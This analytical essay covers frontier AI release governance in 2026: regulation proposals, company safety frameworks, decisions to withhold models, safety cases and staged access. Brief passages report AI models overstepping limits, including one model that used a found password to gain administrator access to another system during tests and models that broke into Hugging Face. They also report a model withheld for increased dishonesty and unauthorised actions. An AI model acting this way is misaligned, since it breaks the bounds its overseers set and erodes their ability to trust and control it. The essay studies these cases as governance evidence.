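GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Together these make 68 cases, apparently counting the two markets separately. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each, and tentatively attributed 56 primarily to regulation. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

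Regulation therefore explains most of the delays, but most releases weren't delayed. If we count each release once for the EU and once for the UK, regulation was the main cause of a delay or absence in 56 of 750 cases, or about 7%. Meta accounts for a disproportionate share, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU.

Delayed models were sometimes partly available. The most serious case GovAI found was Claude 3 Opus, then the best model in the world by Epoch AI's index. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, but developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day.

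The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The UK has similar rules but fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to tougher enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

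The causes are also uncertain because companies rarely publish their full reasons and may be quick to blame a rule they dislike. GovAI measured delays relative to the American release, so its data would miss any case where European rules led a company to postpone a launch everywhere. The study is good evidence that Europeans seldom had to wait longer than Americans, but it doesn't measure how much time safety rules add to a release worldwide.

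In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now hinder European access more than European regulation does.

### The proposals of November 2026

In June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like aeroplanes, with a qualified third party testing each large model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would tie fines to a developer's global revenue and raise them for repeat violations, according to Quartz (2026).

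His November essay extends this to the period before release. Amodei sets out five principles for a federal law. Besides embedded evaluators and a waiting period before new models help to build their successors, he wants:

- a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with government power to block training and internal use as well as release
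- capability thresholds set by a qualified agency, which could block any model that passed one without sufficient safeguards

The last principle is the most demanding. According to Hot Air's summary, the agency could act even if the model posed no imminent danger. The developer would have to show that its safeguards had kept up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that states could pass stricter rules and that a company would remain liable for harm even if it had followed the law.

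Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, because even a perfectly aligned system could become too hard for people to understand or control. Companies would agree on a series of capability limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. The test for the first limit would mainly be whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve.

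OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each step, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A lower score means better prediction, and developers can measure it throughout training without writing new tests. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a total log-probability of −1,000, so they predict it equally well. The model that divides it into 400 tokens has a perplexity of e²·⁵, or about 12.2, while the one that divides it into 500 has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4.

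Measuring per character would solve that problem, but perplexity would still miss gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. A company could therefore stay within its limit while its model became much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code.

### Whether regulators would serve the companies they regulate

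David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, makes a similar case in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would shut out newcomers, and that Amodei says little about who would control the officials who could block a model.

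The objection about newcomers is weaker for rules that start at 10²⁶ operations, since a company that can afford such a training run can probably afford a safety assessment. It gets stronger if lawmakers choose a lower threshold, or keep the same one as computing becomes cheaper. The objection about officials is harder to dismiss, because a government could use a blocking power to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. Amodei proposes restricting the power to specific risks and requiring safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A right to a quick court appeal would also help, but a company could still lose months waiting for a ruling.

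Letting companies regulate themselves also creates a conflict of interest. Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that an unregulated race for market share and investment is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

### Whether an agency could keep up

Sacks also predicts long queues. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares the plan to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and warns that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. This concern is hard for Amodei to dismiss, because he himself complains that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process.

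The length of a queue depends on how many models the agency can examine at once. If the industry released a new flagship about every eight days and each review took 28 days, an average of 3.5 models would be under review at any time. An agency that could handle only three would fall steadily further behind, while one that could handle five or six would usually keep up. Five or six review teams is a manageable number, but each would need people who could test a frontier model well, and the laboratories want to hire the same people. Licensed private evaluators would add capacity, but some of the government's own experts would have to check their work.

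### Whether the rules could be enforced

thezvi supports mandatory reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company couldn't game. He raises the same concern about tests, which achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei's power to block is a direct answer, provided that someone outside the company judges the result. The OpenAI proposal lacks such an answer so far, because it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Until it names someone, it is closer to the Accord than to a law.

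Hot Air objects that an American law would bind only American laboratories, while Chinese developers continued to release strong models. This is partly right, because a country can't inspect training in another country or recall weights that people have already downloaded. But it can apply its rules to any company that sells a model in its market, as the EU does. Amodei would tighten export controls on chips to preserve the American lead and give American companies time to be careful, so his plan depends on those controls working as well as on the safety rules.

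Others think the proposals would allow too much. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would avoid arguments about which safeguards are sufficient, but officials would still need a way to recognise a model that is too capable, preferably before its developer finishes training it.

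## The release decision: who makes it and when the answer has been no

No law requires official approval before a release, so the developer decides, usually by following a procedure in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### OpenAI

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In May 2026, the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The procedure relies on two reports.

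Staff first write a Capabilities Report with the automated evaluation results and anything that affects how to interpret them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for slower and deeper tests.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. It lists each way the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, the limits of that evidence, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI writes that the group will try to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". These options don't include refusing release outright,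 though demanding safeguards that nobody can build yet would have the same effect.

The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk, reject the SAG's advice, or decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for a year and leadership can reappoint them, so a member who often objects has reason to worry about not being reappointed.

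Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework, but they cannot hold up a release.

### Anthropic

Anthropic built its original Responsible Scaling Policy on what it calls if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic backed these commitments with a promise to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes that promise as the only part of the policy that worked as a brake, since the rest described process.

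Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the promise with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are goals it publishes and grades itself against. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in force since 8 July. It combines the roadmap with risk reports, outside review of those reports, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments concerning competitors.

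The new policy, which removed Anthropic's strictest rule, took effect on the same day that staff first got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model so far. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the rule in order to go ahead with Mythos, because it judged the model's risk to be very low and might not have had to pause under the old policy either.

GovAI defends the change with some reservations. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow, and that the new policy's effect will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how competitors react. Honesty matters because outsiders who rely on a promise that the company will abandon under pressure may neglect other protections. But a clear promise is useful even if the company might break it, because employees and journalists can point to the breach, and it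 is much harder for them to accuse a company of failing a goal that it grades itself.

Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the deployment decision and kept the board informed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, has authority over certain board seats. But the seven co-founders also have special rights. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi closely read the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares and concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust good for corporate governance but not designed for AI safety.

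### Google DeepMind and Meta

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* require a safety case before a model that has reached a "critical capability level" becomes generally available. Staff write the safety case to argue that they have reduced the associated risks to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must find the argument adequate before the public release.

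Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sorts models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a model gives significant help, Meta doesn't release it until safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. If a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk, it stops development. A leadership team reviews the assessment and can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

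All four companies therefore leave the decision to their own senior people. The companies differ mainly in what those people must have before they decide, and Google's requirement of a reasoned argument is the most demanding on paper.

### How developers judge residual risk

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't define this with a number. Its Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create.

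A numerical limit on acceptable risk would be hard to defend, because nobody knows the probability of a biological attack to within a factor of ten. But without one, two careful people can read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither can show that the other has misapplied the standard, so in practice the chief executive decides how much risk to accept.

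The fourth consideration, the risk from other models, is the most open to abuse. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and gives it no safeguards. Attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strict safeguards now prevent fewer attacks than before while costing just as much. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements in that case, if it can rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also meet three conditions:

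- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95% of attempts and a rival's stop 10%, the third condition would permit OpenAI to drop to 15%. Only the first condition would prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The requirement to announce the change publicly is probably the most effective of the three, since a company would find it embarrassing to explain why it had weakened its safeguards.

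Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion by writing in its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework has a similar effect, because a model can't uniquely enable an attack that another available model already enables. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for choosing which risks to track, one of which is that a harm must be "net new".

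These clauses make sense for each company separately, but if all of them have one, the least careful developer strongly influences what the others may do.

### Four decisions to hold back a model

In 2026, the public learned of four cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic decided not to release a model when it otherwise would have.

| Model | Date | Trigger | Decision | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
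| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Hacking ability | No general release; access for selected partners | A safer model of the same class went on general release in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability | Slow development and strengthen safeguards | Cleared on 1 September, launched on 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | More dishonesty, and more action without permission, than GPT-6 Astra | Cancel the planned October release | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed by late November |
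| New Anthropic frontier models | Disclosed on 30 November | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | Pause general release | No end date announced |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its decision did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. By its own account, the policy would have allowed a general release, and the company chose to hold the model back. Version 3.1 of the policy took effect on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced the model.

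Anthropic was more careful than its rules required, which can be read in its favour. But this also means the rules failed to cover the most serious release problem the company had faced. If Anthropic had been under more financial pressure in April, the policy would not have stopped it from selling Mythos to everyone.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, as quoted by Tech Trenches.

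#### GPT-6 Astra

A written rule clearly started this delay. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of evaluations, together with experts' assessments, led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced this the next day. A developer acting purely at its own discretion might have waited for firmer results before telling the public.

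It is less clear what the rule required next. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework's table of thresholds requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter controls and let the rest continue.

The longer interruptions, the two-week pause in training and the hold on a large reinforcement learning run, resulted instead from the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part. The hold ended on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

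OpenAI can argue that it complied. In early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed the finding, it had put new requirements in place. But outsiders can't check these requirements against a Critical standard, because the 2025 framework doesn't contain one. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Its August and September announcements list many specific measures for Astra, but they don't mention an update or set a general standard for the next Critical model.

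So the rule required OpenAI to react, but the company had discretion over nearly everything about how it did so. The written threshold was still useful because it gave the company a reason to act within a day, and critics can compare what the company did with the text.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

KTVU reports that researchers at OpenAI raised the safety concerns that led the company to halt the model, and that OpenAI said it had to balance capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is the best evidence in the four cases that staff without a formal veto can influence a release.

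The decision is hard to attribute to a written rule. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it behaved worse than the earlier model, but OpenAI's framework applies to a new version when it might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Astra was only slightly more capable than the earlier model, which OpenAI had already classified as Critical, so the capability rules gave little reason to stop it.

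Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that a release is safe because the model reliably follows instructions and stays within its limits. A model that acts without permission weakens that argument. But the framework sets no maximum rate of dishonesty or unauthorised action, and its examples of evidence are explicitly illustrative, so somebody at OpenAI had to decide that this model was too much worse than the last one.

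I expect more cases of this kind. Capability thresholds are useful when a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor because it can do more, but much less useful when it is about as capable and less trustworthy.

#### Anthropic's hold on new frontier models

Amodei disclosed the fourth decision in his essay of 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard it believes more capable models require. The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had separately limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

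News reports often confused this hold with another delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage about classifiers but reports that the hold on release gives researchers six more weeks. The six-week delay applies to pre-training for a future model, which Anthropic moved from a November start to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two delays.

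| | Hold on general release | Delay of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| What waits | Finished or nearly finished models | A model that doesn't exist yet |
| Reason given | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Protecting the weights from theft, and better alignment |
| Length | Until the classifiers improve | At least six weeks |
| What Anthropic loses | Sales it could make now | Part of its lead later |

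Of the two, the hold matters more to customers, but less is known about it. Amodei didn't name the models, describe the standard or say when the hold began. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold either began after that or didn't apply to those updates.

Anthropic evidently has some internal standard for classifiers, and the models it was about to release didn't meet it. That is closer to a rule than the Mythos decision was. But if the company can revise the standard privately, outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers eventually met it or Anthropic relaxed it.

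### Whether internal rules bind anyone

Critics object that developers write their own conditions, apply them and then grade the result. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison between outside monitors at Anthropic and the regulators who oversee banks, arguing that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't. Karpf also doubts that a company's moral concerns can ever line up with its financial interests, and remarks that Amodei's worries led him to write an essay but not to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares.

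thezvi has a similar doubt about Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. In thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the question is why anyone should expect the company to notice that it had reached that point, and then to act on it.

The second complaint is that outsiders can't verify a delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. Meanwhile, the products that earn money this quarter came out on schedule.

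#### What the companies gave up

The usual argument that the companies' caution was sincere is that it set them back, and a company that only wanted to look careful would have chosen something less damaging. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads its closest rival by three months, a six-week delay could erase half of that lead.

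According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number suggests the systems needed work, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

It is less clear that investors saw the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches concedes that the essay may have had little to do with the rise, because the stock was joining an index that day and index funds had to buy it. But a delay that investors ignore or reward is weaker evidence of sincerity than one that visibly hurts the company. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months is more convincing, because the model was finished and customers wanted it.

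#### What the securities filing adds

Anthropic told investors about the pre-training delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. It said it had recently delayed pre-training of a new frontier base model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal liability, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something.

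The filing is good evidence for that one fact, but it doesn't confirm the original date or show that the delay was long enough. It concerns pre-training, so it isn't evidence for the hold on releases.

The filing's general warnings are much weaker evidence. Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Listing a risk protects the company from lawsuits whether or not it expects the harm to occur. Anthropic's acknowledgement that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them is still striking.

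thezvi thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear costs for safety in the filing, partly to sound like a normal company. He also finds that it treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI. A company writing for investors has reason to sound as ordinary as possible, while one writing for the public has reason to sound careful, so the truth about Anthropic's priorities probably lies somewhere between the prospectus and the essays.

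Legal pressure also brought out details that voluntary reports had not. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, four models reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one session, an early version of a model couldn't solve its task, found a stored password, and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system.

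#### What outside assessors can check

Outsiders have tested some of the companies' claims. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report. thezvi thinks a determined company could game such reports, but values them because they often contain facts that embarrass the company.

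But these reviews mostly concern risks and evidence. No published review examined a particular decision to release or withhold a model, with access to the reports considered and the objections raised. An assessor could do this with fairly little effort. A developer would give the assessor its planned release date and conditions in advance, and the assessor would later confirm whether the date had moved and whether the model had met the conditions or the developer had changed them. This would answer most of Tech Trenches' complaint about verification without revealing secrets to competitors.

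#### How much the four cases can tell us

In all four cases the company chose caution, and in at least three of them it did so mainly at its own discretion. We can't estimate from these cases how often discretion leads to caution, because we know only about decisions that the companies announced or the press uncovered. If an executive overruled the SAG to launch on time, OpenAI would have no reason to publicise it.

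Amodei also defends voluntary restraint more broadly, with an idea he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts good staff, and that its rivals then copy the practice to compete for them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. The spread of safety frameworks to 11 other companies supports his argument. But companies can also follow each other in abandoning a practice. A rival that copied Anthropic's promise to pause would now have a good excuse for dropping it.

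I think internal rules constrain a developer weakly, but enough to matter. They work best when they force a company to announce something at a definite moment, as the Critical threshold did in August. They work least well at the final step, because the person who would have to say no also answers for the company's revenue. That is a reason to want some outside check on that step, even if everyone involved has behaved well so far.

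### What safety cases would add

OpenAI announced in September that it wanted to move towards safety cases, beginning with training. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "customers cannot use this model to attack well-defended systems". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

The Preparedness Framework already contains much of this structure. For every known way that harm could happen, it requires OpenAI to be able to support at least one claim that, if true, would mean the harm is prevented. For malicious users, the claim can concern refusals, monitoring or trusted access, as in the earlier example of biological weapons. For a misaligned model, the claim can be that the model can't cause the harm on its own, has good values, follows instructions, will be caught by oversight, or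 lacks the necessary permissions.

The argument therefore has to succeed for every pathway, while each pathway needs only one claim that holds. Suppose a release has six pathways and the developer relies on a single claim for each, with a 90% chance that the claim is true. The chance that all six are covered is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

If the developer has two independent claims for each pathway, the chance that at least one holds is 99%, and the chance that all six are covered is

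0.99⁶ ≈ 94%

In the first version, each claim looked fairly safe by itself, but the whole argument was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A list of safeguards, each with a good test result, can easily hide this problem. A safety case should reveal it, because the author has to show how the claims fit together.

Astra shows what a reader might look for in a safety case. OpenAI expects that the model has some universal jailbreaks, so the argument about malicious users can't rest only on the model's resistance to misuse. It also has to rely on monitoring and restricted access. For the risk that the model is misaligned, one obvious safeguard is that monitors can read its reasoning, but this safeguard is weaker for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The case would have to address whether monitoring the model's actions makes up for the difference. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the claim that the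 model follows instructions was in doubt, and a good safety case would have identified which other claims depended on it.

A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that the model is safe enough, so weak tests leave a gap in its argument. If the developer relies on tests for danger instead, it can release the model when they find nothing, and weak tests make release easier. Safety cases are particularly useful for training runs, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had not reached that level.

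Safety cases have two serious limitations. First, they cover only the pathways their writers have thought of, and OpenAI's framework refers to "known" ones. OpenAI's 2025 list of dangers did not include the combination behind the Hugging Face breach. Second, a company that both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it may convince itself, because people who have worked on a launch for months can usually produce an argument that it is safe.

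Both problems are smaller if people who gain nothing from the launch read the case before the decision and look for flaws in it. OpenAI allows the SAG to seek independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives, but doesn't require it to. Requiring that review, and publishing the reviewers' objections with the company's answers, would probably constrain the release decision more than any improvement in how the company writes the case.

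## Staged release: widening access, and withdrawing it

In a staged release, a developer chooses who gets a model first, then widens access in steps, deciding before each one whether to continue. With only a few users at first, fewer people can misuse the model while the developer learns how it behaves outside internal tests. If the first users maintain important software, they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. If something goes wrong, the developer can stop widening access or withdraw it, as long as it hasn't handed over anything it can't take back.

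A developer can stage a release by giving some users access before others, or by giving everyone access but blocking the most dangerous abilities for most of them. It can offer an app or an API (an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model) before it lets anyone download the weights. It can also start in some countries and add others later. The main releases of 2026 combined several of these methods.

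### GPT-2 and the range of release options

OpenAI set the pattern in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts. It also wanted time to test the model for bias and prepare for misuse, and to give society time to adapt, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains.

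OpenAI later reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and gave this as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. The fears of misuse may have been exaggerated, or the small versions may have been too weak to interest anyone with bad intentions. Staging by size always leaves this doubt, because each stage tests a weaker model than the one the developer will release next. The stages gave OpenAI time, but it couldn't see what people did with the copies they had downloaded, and it couldn't have taken those copies back.

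Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 report, later arranged the release options by openness in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). They range from a fully closed model, which nobody outside the developer can use, through staged release, hosted access on the developer's own site, API access, and downloadable weights, to full openness, which adds the code and training data. Staged release differs from the others because it is a way of moving between them. The developer can withdraw a model until it makes the weights downloadable, because until then they stay on servers it controls.

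A stage can also end before the developer intends. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that stages have no standard length and that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### How the 2026 models reached their users

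| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got access | What the developer withheld from others | Stated condition for widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | The whole model | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more | The whole model | The same, in stronger terms |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable); existing partners (Mythos) | Most help with hacking, biology and chemistry | A broader trusted access programme, with no date |
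| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, then paying users | Advanced cybersecurity work | No measurable condition |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders | The whole model | Testers' feedback and improved guardrails |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Paying customers | The version without cyber guardrails | |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and *Project Glasswing* (2026) set up the first stage of access. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the project was made public.

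Anthropic planned to try the new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote in the same post that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access.

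One week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were now robust enough and released Fable 5 to everyone. It had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch, so the safeguards may well have improved quickly. But outsiders had no published standard for checking the company's change of mind.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 does not have the cyber safeguards, and a planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

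This makes widening access much simpler, because the developer only has to switch off a filter for a particular group. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for admitting more people to Mythos 5. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for life scientists. The November models keep the arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards.

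#### OpenAI

OpenAI released Astra first to businesses, which could use it to address weaknesses in their own systems, and then to paying ChatGPT users, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of alpha testers, to be followed by members of Daybreak Blue, part of its access programme for defenders.

OpenAI also varies the safeguards between customers of the same product. Accounts that it considers higher risk get a version that refuses a broader range of cyber requests. If a monitor flags that Astra may be about to do something unauthorised, ChatGPT or Codex users may get a chance to review the action, while an API task stops. This difference is sensible because there may be nobody watching an API task.

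OpenAI expected these safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted. It promised to keep adjusting them and to expand access through Daybreak, but didn't specify what result would justify the next step.

#### Google

Google began with smaller models. On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, would be available only to governments and trusted partners. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and widely used technology platforms.

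Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may use the models for tasks such as reverse engineering and authorised attack simulations. They must limit access to their internal security teams and track each employee's use, and they may not share or resell access.

Fairwind members were also the first to get Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship, on 30 September. As vetted defenders, they got access without guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's promise to gather testers' feedback and improve the guardrails before opening the model to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible". Google gave no date for the wider release, according to BOL News' *Google restricts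 new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

The restricted stage lasted 13 days. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that on 13 October Google opened Argon to paying customers and Fairwind to hundreds more partners. According to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google had evaluated the model for malicious use, misalignment and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the model reads). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which explains the company's approach, was published on the day of the wider release, so outsiders could not comment on it beforehand.

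Developers sometimes limit access for reasons other than safety. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people who use Gemini for free still had no access. Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks because it didn't know whether it had enough computing power. A developer can present limited capacity, or a wish to serve paying customers first, as caution, but this is harder to do if it has published a safety condition.

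### What a stage can reveal

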